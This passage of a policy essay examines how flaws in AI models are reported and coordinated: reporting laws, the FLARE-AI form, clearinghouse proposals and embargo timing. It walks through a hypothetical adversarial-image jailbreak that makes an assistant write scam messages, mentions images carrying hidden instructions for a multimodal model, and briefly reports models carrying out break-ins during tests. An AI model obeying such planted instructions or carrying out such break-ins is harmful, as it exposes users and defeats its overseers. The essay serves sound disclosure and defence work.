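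A model is also software, however, and CISA works under a broad legal definition of a vulnerability. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page quotes the definition as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help "the defeat of a security control". The spoken instruction in the video fits reasonably well, because it gets private data past the protections meant for it. A phrase that makes an image generator undress someone fits badly, because the rule it defeats is about content rather than security. CISA's authority is also limited to vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure, which might include those in an assistant used by a bank but not in one used only for recipes.

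Anthropic seems to expect jailbreaks to be reported separately from the clearinghouse, since it listed joining the clearinghouse as a commitment beyond its promise to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. For now, a tester who finds a flaw in an AI model would do better to submit it directly to VINCE. CERT/CC has accepted jailbreaks there before, and CISA still directs people to VINCE for traditional disclosure, as the law firm Wiley points out in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

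#### Doubts about capacity

Even for ordinary software, Gold Eagle may receive more reports than it can handle. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who reviewed Amazon's paper on Fable 5, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). Without more analysts, according to the article, reports could wait for weeks or months. Moussouris also worried that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, who could break into one database instead of a thousand organisations.

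Others doubt that the government needed a new body. Alex Stamos would rather restaff CISA, which Congress made responsible for warning people about flaws. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects people to keep reporting to software makers first and to use the clearinghouse only when a flaw needs national coordination. That division of labour would be sensible, and it would suit jailbreaks that affect several developers if the government decided to accept reports of them.

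Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that repairs are the bottleneck. She cites Anthropic's record of the software bugs its models have found, in which only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid reports, or about 6%, had led to a patch. She adds that Anthropic had not kept the record up to date, so the true share may be higher. Still, a clearinghouse that only speeds up reporting would add to the backlog of unpatched bugs.

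### Whether compulsory reporting discourages testing

The day after the order, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026). Google's long public silence about its model's break-ins somewhat supports Warner's argument, although the company had told the authorities.

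Modest evidence also suggests that compulsory notices reduce harm. In 2011, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people about stolen data, and estimated that these laws cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6% on average. But the laws covered incidents, and people who received the notices could act on them, for example by watching their bank accounts. A regulator that receives a description of a jailbreak can do much less unless it passes the description on.

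These duties may discourage testing because they depend on what a company knows. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, explains that the CRA's reporting period starts when a manufacturer becomes aware of an exploited flaw, and that the Act doesn't require a search through old products. A company that searches thoroughly for flaws can therefore acquire duties that a competitor avoids by searching less. Anthropic, for example, found break-ins by its models when it searched its own old test runs. If a law had penalized companies for such discoveries but not for leaving the records unread, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against the search.

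For incidents, I think the worry is fairly weak.

Customers, victims and journalists often learn of an incident, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that a complaint or media report starts the reporting period just as an internal discovery does. A company therefore gains little by not looking for incidents that somebody else is likely to tell it about. Red-team findings are different because the red team may be the only people who know about them.

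Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with conventional cyberattacks, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They reported in 2023 that lawyers often tell investigators to keep recommendations out of writing, or to produce no written report at all. This shows that companies will go without useful records when they expect an outsider to read them. The lawyers were mainly afraid of lawsuits, not regulators, so the study doesn't show that a reporting duty would have the same effect. Nobody appears to have measured how reporting duties affect AI red teaming, and the laws are probably too new for that.

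Under a reporting law alone, developers could avoid having to report problems by not testing for them. The AI Act partly addresses this by also requiring developers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. They can still choose easy tests, which is one reason common test standards matter to a reporting law.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want policymakers to hear about jailbreaks as well as incidents. A duty to report every jailbreak would be unworkable. FAR.AI's expert found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 alone, and a regulator would learn little more from separate reports than from one describing the pattern. A narrower duty could cover jailbreaks that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or that work on several developers' models, and let a company group related attacks in one report. Legislators would first need a severity scale to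 set the reporting threshold, and the only detailed draft of one from a developer is limited to cyberattacks.

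## FLARE-AI and the proposal for a central clearinghouse

Under the reporting laws, testers have to work out where to send a finding. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen affected organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI, the web form they released in July 2026, is meant to produce one report for everyone affected. People can already write reports with it, but at launch it could deliver them to only a few organisations. Other groups have proposed how to handle reports once they arrive, but they disagree about how long to keep them secret and who should be in charge.

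### From disputed flaws to a standard report

A company can dismiss a report by saying that the behaviour it describes is normal for its model. To prevent this, Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each developer write down in advance what its system is for and which known problems it won't fix in the next year. The developer of an image generator might promise pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. Anyone who got a gory picture from an innocent prompt could then cite the promise when reporting it.

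This scheme lets a developer avoid reports by promising very little. Mistral, for example, published only a sparse description of an early model because it expected other companies to build the model into their own systems. Cattell and colleagues therefore added a rule that once enough people use a model for some purpose, its developer must accept reports about that purpose too, but they didn't settle how many people are enough.

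Under their process, a tester submits sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer can reject the report if the samples don't show the problem, if the behaviour is within the system's stated purpose, or if the statistics are poor. The tester can then appeal to an independent panel, which can look at the developer's confidential data without publishing it. If the panel accepts the report, the samples stay on file and software reruns them on later versions, because a flaw that disappears in one version may return in the next. Rerunning them would be particularly useful for image flaws, which could return after a change to the encoder or the resizing step.

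Hundreds of red teamers tried the process at the hacker conference DEF CON. They received detailed descriptions of what the model was for, wrote reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to a panel. The trial showed that the process can work when the developer has agreed to take part. A large company seems less likely to let outsiders overrule it on a product with hundreds of millions of users.

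The next version of the proposal came in the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop had called for legal protections and standard practices for outside testers, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The paper offered wording for those protections, a standard flaw report and a plan for a Disclosure Coordination Center. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the report would include how often the bad output appears and how to reproduce it. The Center would send the report to everyone who might have to act, including data suppliers, app makers and the websites that host models. It would also decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle developers' requests for more time.

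### What 12 reporting systems ask for

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems, including developer-run forms, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and AI incident databases. These systems vary widely in how much information they collect.

| System | Accepts reports about | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 |
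| Anthropic's vulnerability form | Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Any system | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 |

The comparison and the interviews that followed revealed five problems:

1. Testers can't find the right form. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had one, and even fewer had heard of CERT/CC.
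2. The systems accept different kinds of flaws and sort them into different categories.
3. Most forms collect too little of what developers need. "Claude" can mean several models, each with different modes, and people may use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product.
4. Reports seldom travel. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass them to competitors.
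5. Hardly any system gives guidance on evidence that is illegal to hold, such as images of child abuse.

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Staff who handle reports said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, because that determines how fast they have to act, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this on their forms.

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The list of organisations doesn't include Microsoft, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, which ran four of the eight services in CERT/CC's 2025 notice on jailbreaks. Testers wanted a short form and the people who receive reports wanted a long one, so the team built a short form that adds questions when earlier answers make them relevant.

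### How the form works

A FLARE-AI user first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already hurt anyone, whether an attacker could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the form does not accept. The first two answers determine which of four types the report falls under. For example, a flaw that an attacker could use but that has not yet harmed anyone is a vulnerability, while a flaw that is dangerous without an attacker is a hazard.

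The user then fills in six required fields, although a passage in the paper's appendix says six to eight. They cover the reporter, the system, the kind of flaw, a description, the effects and the time. Reporters can stay anonymous.

The longer version has up to 30 fields, including fields for the steps to reproduce the flaw, success rates, files with a description of each, and session identifiers, which let a developer find the conversation in its records. Users rate the harm to one person separately from the harm to society. This matters for a flaw such as subtly wrong advice, which may barely affect one user but does real damage when millions receive it.

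At the end the user can download the report in JSON-LD, a file format with standard labels that other software can read. A program at CERT/CC could then read the model's version number without anyone copying it from an email. If the user has named a particular model, the software also suggests the developer, suitable coordinators and incident databases as recipients, and the user decides which to keep.

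Much of the delivery system was unfinished at the launch. Longpre and colleagues describe automatic notifications and status updates that go back to the reporter, but Zhu and colleagues say in their launch post that the demonstration mostly produces a file and a list of intended recipients. It sends reports only to the few organisations that have agreed to take them. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part.

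There is no evidence yet that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tried early prototypes with real flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't tell which model they are using. This is good evidence that the form has become easier to fill in. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether a busy engineer at a developer will read the completed form.

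### An altered photograph, from first report to retest

Suppose a tester alters ten holiday photographs so slightly that people can't see the changes. When she attaches one of them to a request, a company's assistant sometimes writes scam messages that it would normally refuse to write. She tries each altered photograph with the same 20 requests, and 46 of the 200 attempts succeed, compared with 6 of 200 with the original photographs.

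#### The evidence

She first has to keep the exact files. Saving a picture as a JPEG compresses it, and Cattell and colleagues note that this can be enough to stop an altered image from working. A screenshot, or a reporting form that compresses attachments, could therefore destroy her evidence. She puts the original files in an archive and adds a checksum for each, a short code that changes if the file changes.

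She also records the model's full version name, its settings and the time of each attempt. For each picture, she notes its size in pixels, whether she uploaded it through the website or the programming interface, and anything she knows about how the service resizes it. None of the categories in Longpre and colleagues' comparison covers image preprocessing, so in FLARE-AI she would have to put the picture details under the steps to reproduce the flaw. A separate field would be better, because many testers won't know that preprocessing matters.

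Her success rate is 23%, and the usual formula gives its margin of error at 95% confidence:

0.23 ± 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.23 ± 0.058

The true rate is therefore probably between 17% and 29%, assuming the 200 attempts are independent, which they may not be. If three of the ten photographs produced all 46 successes, most pictures made this way don't work, and the next one could easily fail on every request. She should report the count for each photograph and each request as well as the total.

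#### The recipients and the embargo

A researcher sends her report of an altered picture to the developer and to a coordinator on the same day. Several developers have given the coordinator permission to test their models. Altered pictures that work on one company's model often fail on others, so the coordinator tries hers on two more models before warning the whole industry.

| Model | Successes with altered pictures | Successes with originals |
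|---|---|---|
| First developer's | 46 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| Second developer's | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Third developer's | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

If the alterations had no effect on the second model, a gap this large in their favour would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. So the flaw transfers, and on day 5 the coordinator notifies every major developer. That includes the developer of the third model, because 50 failed attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%.

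All the developers get the same publication date, 60 days after the first report. Sixty days is the usual limit in the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted in August 2026. The developers notified on day 5 have 55 days before publication, far more than the 17 that X got in 2025.

#### The retest

On day 40 the first developer announces a fix. The tester's ten photographs now fail on all 200 attempts. She then makes ten new ones by the same method, and 38 of 200 attempts succeed, which is too close to the earlier 46 to show any improvement. The attack still works, although the developer has blocked her original photographs. It could have blocked them by accident, since a small change to the resizing step can spoil an alteration designed for the old version.

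Transluce sometimes withholds part of the attack inputs so that it can check a fix with material the developer hasn't seen. This works well when testers can run the model themselves. But a company that hosts its own model can find the withheld inputs in its logs, so testing with new images is safer.

The developer tries again, and on day 55 another ten new photographs fail on all 200 attempts. This still doesn't prove that the attack is dead. If it worked 1.5% of the time, 200 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty:

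(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A true rate of 1.5% would be a big improvement on 23%, but someone who tried 50 times would still have about an even chance of getting at least one scam message. About 3,000 attempts in a row would have to fail to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. A program can easily make that many attempts if the developer allows it.

On day 60 the coordinator publishes the type of attack, the model versions and success rates, and each developer's status, but not the images. For the first developer, it should write "no successes in 200 attempts with new images" instead of "fixed", so that anyone who later gets the attack to work can judge how unexpected that result is.

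### Competing designs for handling reports

The tester's coordinator is imaginary. CERT/CC has done parts of the job, and there are several proposals for who should do the rest.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a government office for warnings about what new models can do. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* announced the most recent proposal, a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

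| Design | What it covers | Who coordinates | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Jailbreaks | An independent body | A "reasonable" embargo |
| Transluce | Flaws its own evaluators find | Transluce itself | 60 days for security vulnerabilities |
| O’Brien and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities | An office of the US government | Early enough for others to prepare |
| SAFE draft | Incidents and some near misses | A neutral exchange with independent governance | Four business days to report |

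#### The clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would accept reports year-round from people whose identities it had checked. It would grade the reports against a rubric that all the leading developers had helped write, and outside specialists would judge whether an answer was actually dangerous. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government offices at the same time. After the embargo, it would pay the tester a reward and help them publish.

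The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. The fix times may be the most useful, because every model has jailbreaks and a high count may only mean that more people were looking. If a developer regularly takes four months to fix jailbreaks when its rivals take two weeks, it has a problem that customers should know about.

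#### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce promises developers early warning mainly for security vulnerabilities. To count as one, a flaw must be widely agreed to be undesirable, give attackers meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a feasible technical fix. Universal jailbreaks normally qualify. Transluce classes all other flaws, including hate speech, manipulation and the sexual grooming of children, as behavioural, and decides case by case whether to tell the developer before the public.

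Enkrypt AI's two findings on the Pixtral models would probably have fallen into different categories under these rules. The help with weapons would have been a security matter, and the advice on grooming a behavioural flaw that Transluce could have announced without notice. Both harms are severe, but a parent can act on a warning about grooming at once by keeping a child off the product, whereas hardly anyone can protect themselves against a stranger who has learned to make a weapon.

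OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's safety are not individual bugs that it can directly fix, and gave this as its reason for not paying for reports of them. Under Transluce's policy, which requires a feasible fix, the same argument counts against giving the developer advance notice, since there is little point in waiting for a repair that nobody knows how to make. A developer that wants advance notice therefore has to be willing to say that it can act on it.

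Transluce also uses the policy to meet AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish a disclosure policy and follow it. As Transluce describes it, the requirement is only to have a policy, so two evaluators could presumably set different deadlines and both comply. A developer would at least know each evaluator's terms before testing began.

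#### Capabilities that aren't flaws

O'Brien and colleagues deal with a different kind of discovery, in which a model may do something dangerous that its developer never tried to block, such as helping to design a pathogen. There may be nothing to patch, so the warning has to reach the people who can prepare for the danger. In their scheme, "finders" report to a coordinator, which passes the important reports to "defenders", mostly government agencies but also developers and companies that rent out computing power.

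They would like the list of dangerous capabilities to include deception and manipulation, which could make the scheme relevant to audio. A model that can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of speech may be working as its developer intended, so a report to rival developers would achieve little. But banks that recognise customers by voice could use a few months' notice to find another way to identify them.

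The experts interviewed widely agreed that existing definitions of such capabilities were too vague. Until the definitions improve, companies may report everything to avoid being punished for staying silent, or report nothing if they fear losing their legal protection.

#### SAFE

Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat, among others, drafted the SAFE proposal, which they compare with NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and report to the exchange within four business days. Members would publish preliminary facts within 30 days "when appropriate" and describe their repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of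 their data.

Under these deadlines, if Google had been a member during the Irregular affair and had learned of its model's break-ins on 31 July, SAFE would have had a report by 6 August. A public account would have been due around the end of August, almost three weeks before Google confirmed the story. Google might have argued that publication wasn't appropriate, since it saw no need for an announcement, and the descriptions of the draft don't make clear who would decide. Under the draft, however, a belief that the environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report".

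SAFE wouldn't do much for the tester with the photographs at first, because it starts from incidents and near misses, and hers happened in a deliberate test. It could help afterwards, since the proposal includes publishing reusable tests and detection rules, and a set of altered pictures would make a good reusable test.

### Funding and trust

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating developers pay for the rewards, but they don't say who would pay the analysts. Funding the analysts is the larger problem, because a coordinator that can't check reports can only forward them, and CERT/CC reportedly already lacks the money for enough staff. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to pay, but only for the government's testing of models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes charitable money as unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests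 that the leading developers pool their own money through the Frontier Model Forum. That plan is for evaluations, but a coordinator could use the same arrangement.

A central clearinghouse would cost little by the industry's standards. Ten analysts at $200,000 a year would cost $2 million annually, or $250,000 for each of eight developers. Each developer's share would equal about seven of Anthropic's top prizes for a universal jailbreak. This budget is invented, but the actual cost would have to be a hundred times higher to be a serious reason not to create the clearinghouse.

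Taking the developers' money creates a problem of trust, because a coordinator that has just given a large contributor's product the worst grade of the year may worry about its next budget. Fixing contributions for five years at a time would help, as would refusing refunds to developers that leave. Public money avoids this conflict, but DeepSeek is unlikely to send a list of its weaknesses to an American government office, which is what O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator would be. SAFE's drafters want neutral management so that no single company controls the findings, though the companies that wrote the first draft have their own products to protect.

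Testers need reasons to trust the coordinator too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to check the identity of everyone who submits a report, whereas FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports. Identity checks make it easier to enforce an embargo and to pay people, but they would put off a student who broke a developer's terms of use to find a flaw and doesn't know whether a safe harbour covers her. The clearinghouse could combine the two approaches by accepting a warning from anyone and asking for identification only from people who want a reward or access to other testers' findings.

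### Leaks and duplicate reports

FLARE-AI stores nothing by default. A user can write a report and download it without leaving a copy on the server, so an attacker who breached the server would find little. A clearinghouse can't work that way, because it has to keep reports for weeks while developers fix their models. It would hold working attacks on every major model at once and need security that few non-profits have.

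The form also makes leaks more likely, because a user can select dozens of recipients with a few clicks. If each of 40 recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking the full report, a leak would be more likely than not. Longpre and colleagues plan for this by giving databases only the public part of a report and developers the full details. For a serious jailbreak, the default should be stricter, with the inputs going at first only to the coordinator and the developers whose models the tester has tried.

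A report about an image with hidden instructions normally includes the image. If the recipient uses a multimodal model to sort incoming reports, that model might follow the instructions while it has access to other reports of unpatched flaws. A coordinator should have people or simple software do the first sorting, and open attachments only on an isolated machine.

Duplicate reports are a more mundane problem, but they could make the system fail sooner. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that reports with slightly different prompts could flood it, and suggested software that recognises similar meanings as well as identical text. The paper doesn't list this among the major changes the team made. It would be hard to add because the service keeps no reports to compare new ones with. Each report has its own number, so a developer can tell when the same report has arrived twice, but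 not when two people have found the same flaw. If 30 testers each reported the same flaw to 12 organisations, the recipients would have to deal with 360 messages about it.

A coordinator that keeps reports could group them, although images are harder to group than text because two that look identical may exploit different weaknesses, and the same program may have produced two that look nothing alike. The best way to group attacks is by the fix they require. If one change to a model stops two attacks, they belong to the same case, and the coordinator can give that case one number and one deadline.

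Rewards have to follow the same rule, with one payment per case and a share for anyone who adds something new. FAR.AI's expert found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 by combining known techniques, and a clearinghouse that paid for each one would quickly run out of money. Paying once per case also gives testers less reason to split a finding into pieces.

### Developers who refuse to join

FLARE-AI doesn't strictly need a developer's cooperation, since it is designed to send reports to official email addresses as well as through direct connections. But an emailed report can get only an automatic reply, as Barton-Cooper's email to xAI did, and none of the voluntary designs can make a company read the reports it receives.

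Transluce may withhold advance notice from developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a record of retaliating against testers. This penalty gives companies a selfish reason to adopt such a policy and not retaliate, and it does the public little harm when the finding is a behavioural flaw. For a serious jailbreak it could backfire, because the people harmed by early publication would mostly be people who had no say in the company's policies. Transluce says only that it "may" withhold notice, so it can still warn such a company when the danger is great enough.

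A clearinghouse would also have to decide whether to warn only the developers that pay for it. If it did, a company could save $250,000 and leave its users exposed. Warning every affected developer would allow some companies to let the others pay, but that is much less harmful. Contributors could still receive exclusive benefits, such as a vote on the grading rubric and access to the shared data for training filters.

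Without a law, a fixed publication date is the best way to press developers for repairs, because a notice listing one developer as "no reply after 60 days" beside five that have repaired their models would embarrass that developer in terms customers can understand. Cattell and colleagues' panel could add to that pressure by ruling that a flaw is real even when the developer denies it, though it couldn't order a repair. O'Brien and colleagues go further and want Congress to strengthen compulsory reporting, but that would cover dangerous capabilities and apply only to companies subject to American law.

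An open-weight model may have no developer to contact, because someone can adapt a model, upload it under a false name and never log in again. Both Transluce's policy and the 2025 plan for a coordination centre allow for warnings to the companies that host models, which can attach a notice to the model's page or take the model down. Nobody can notify the people who have already downloaded it unless the host recorded who they were.
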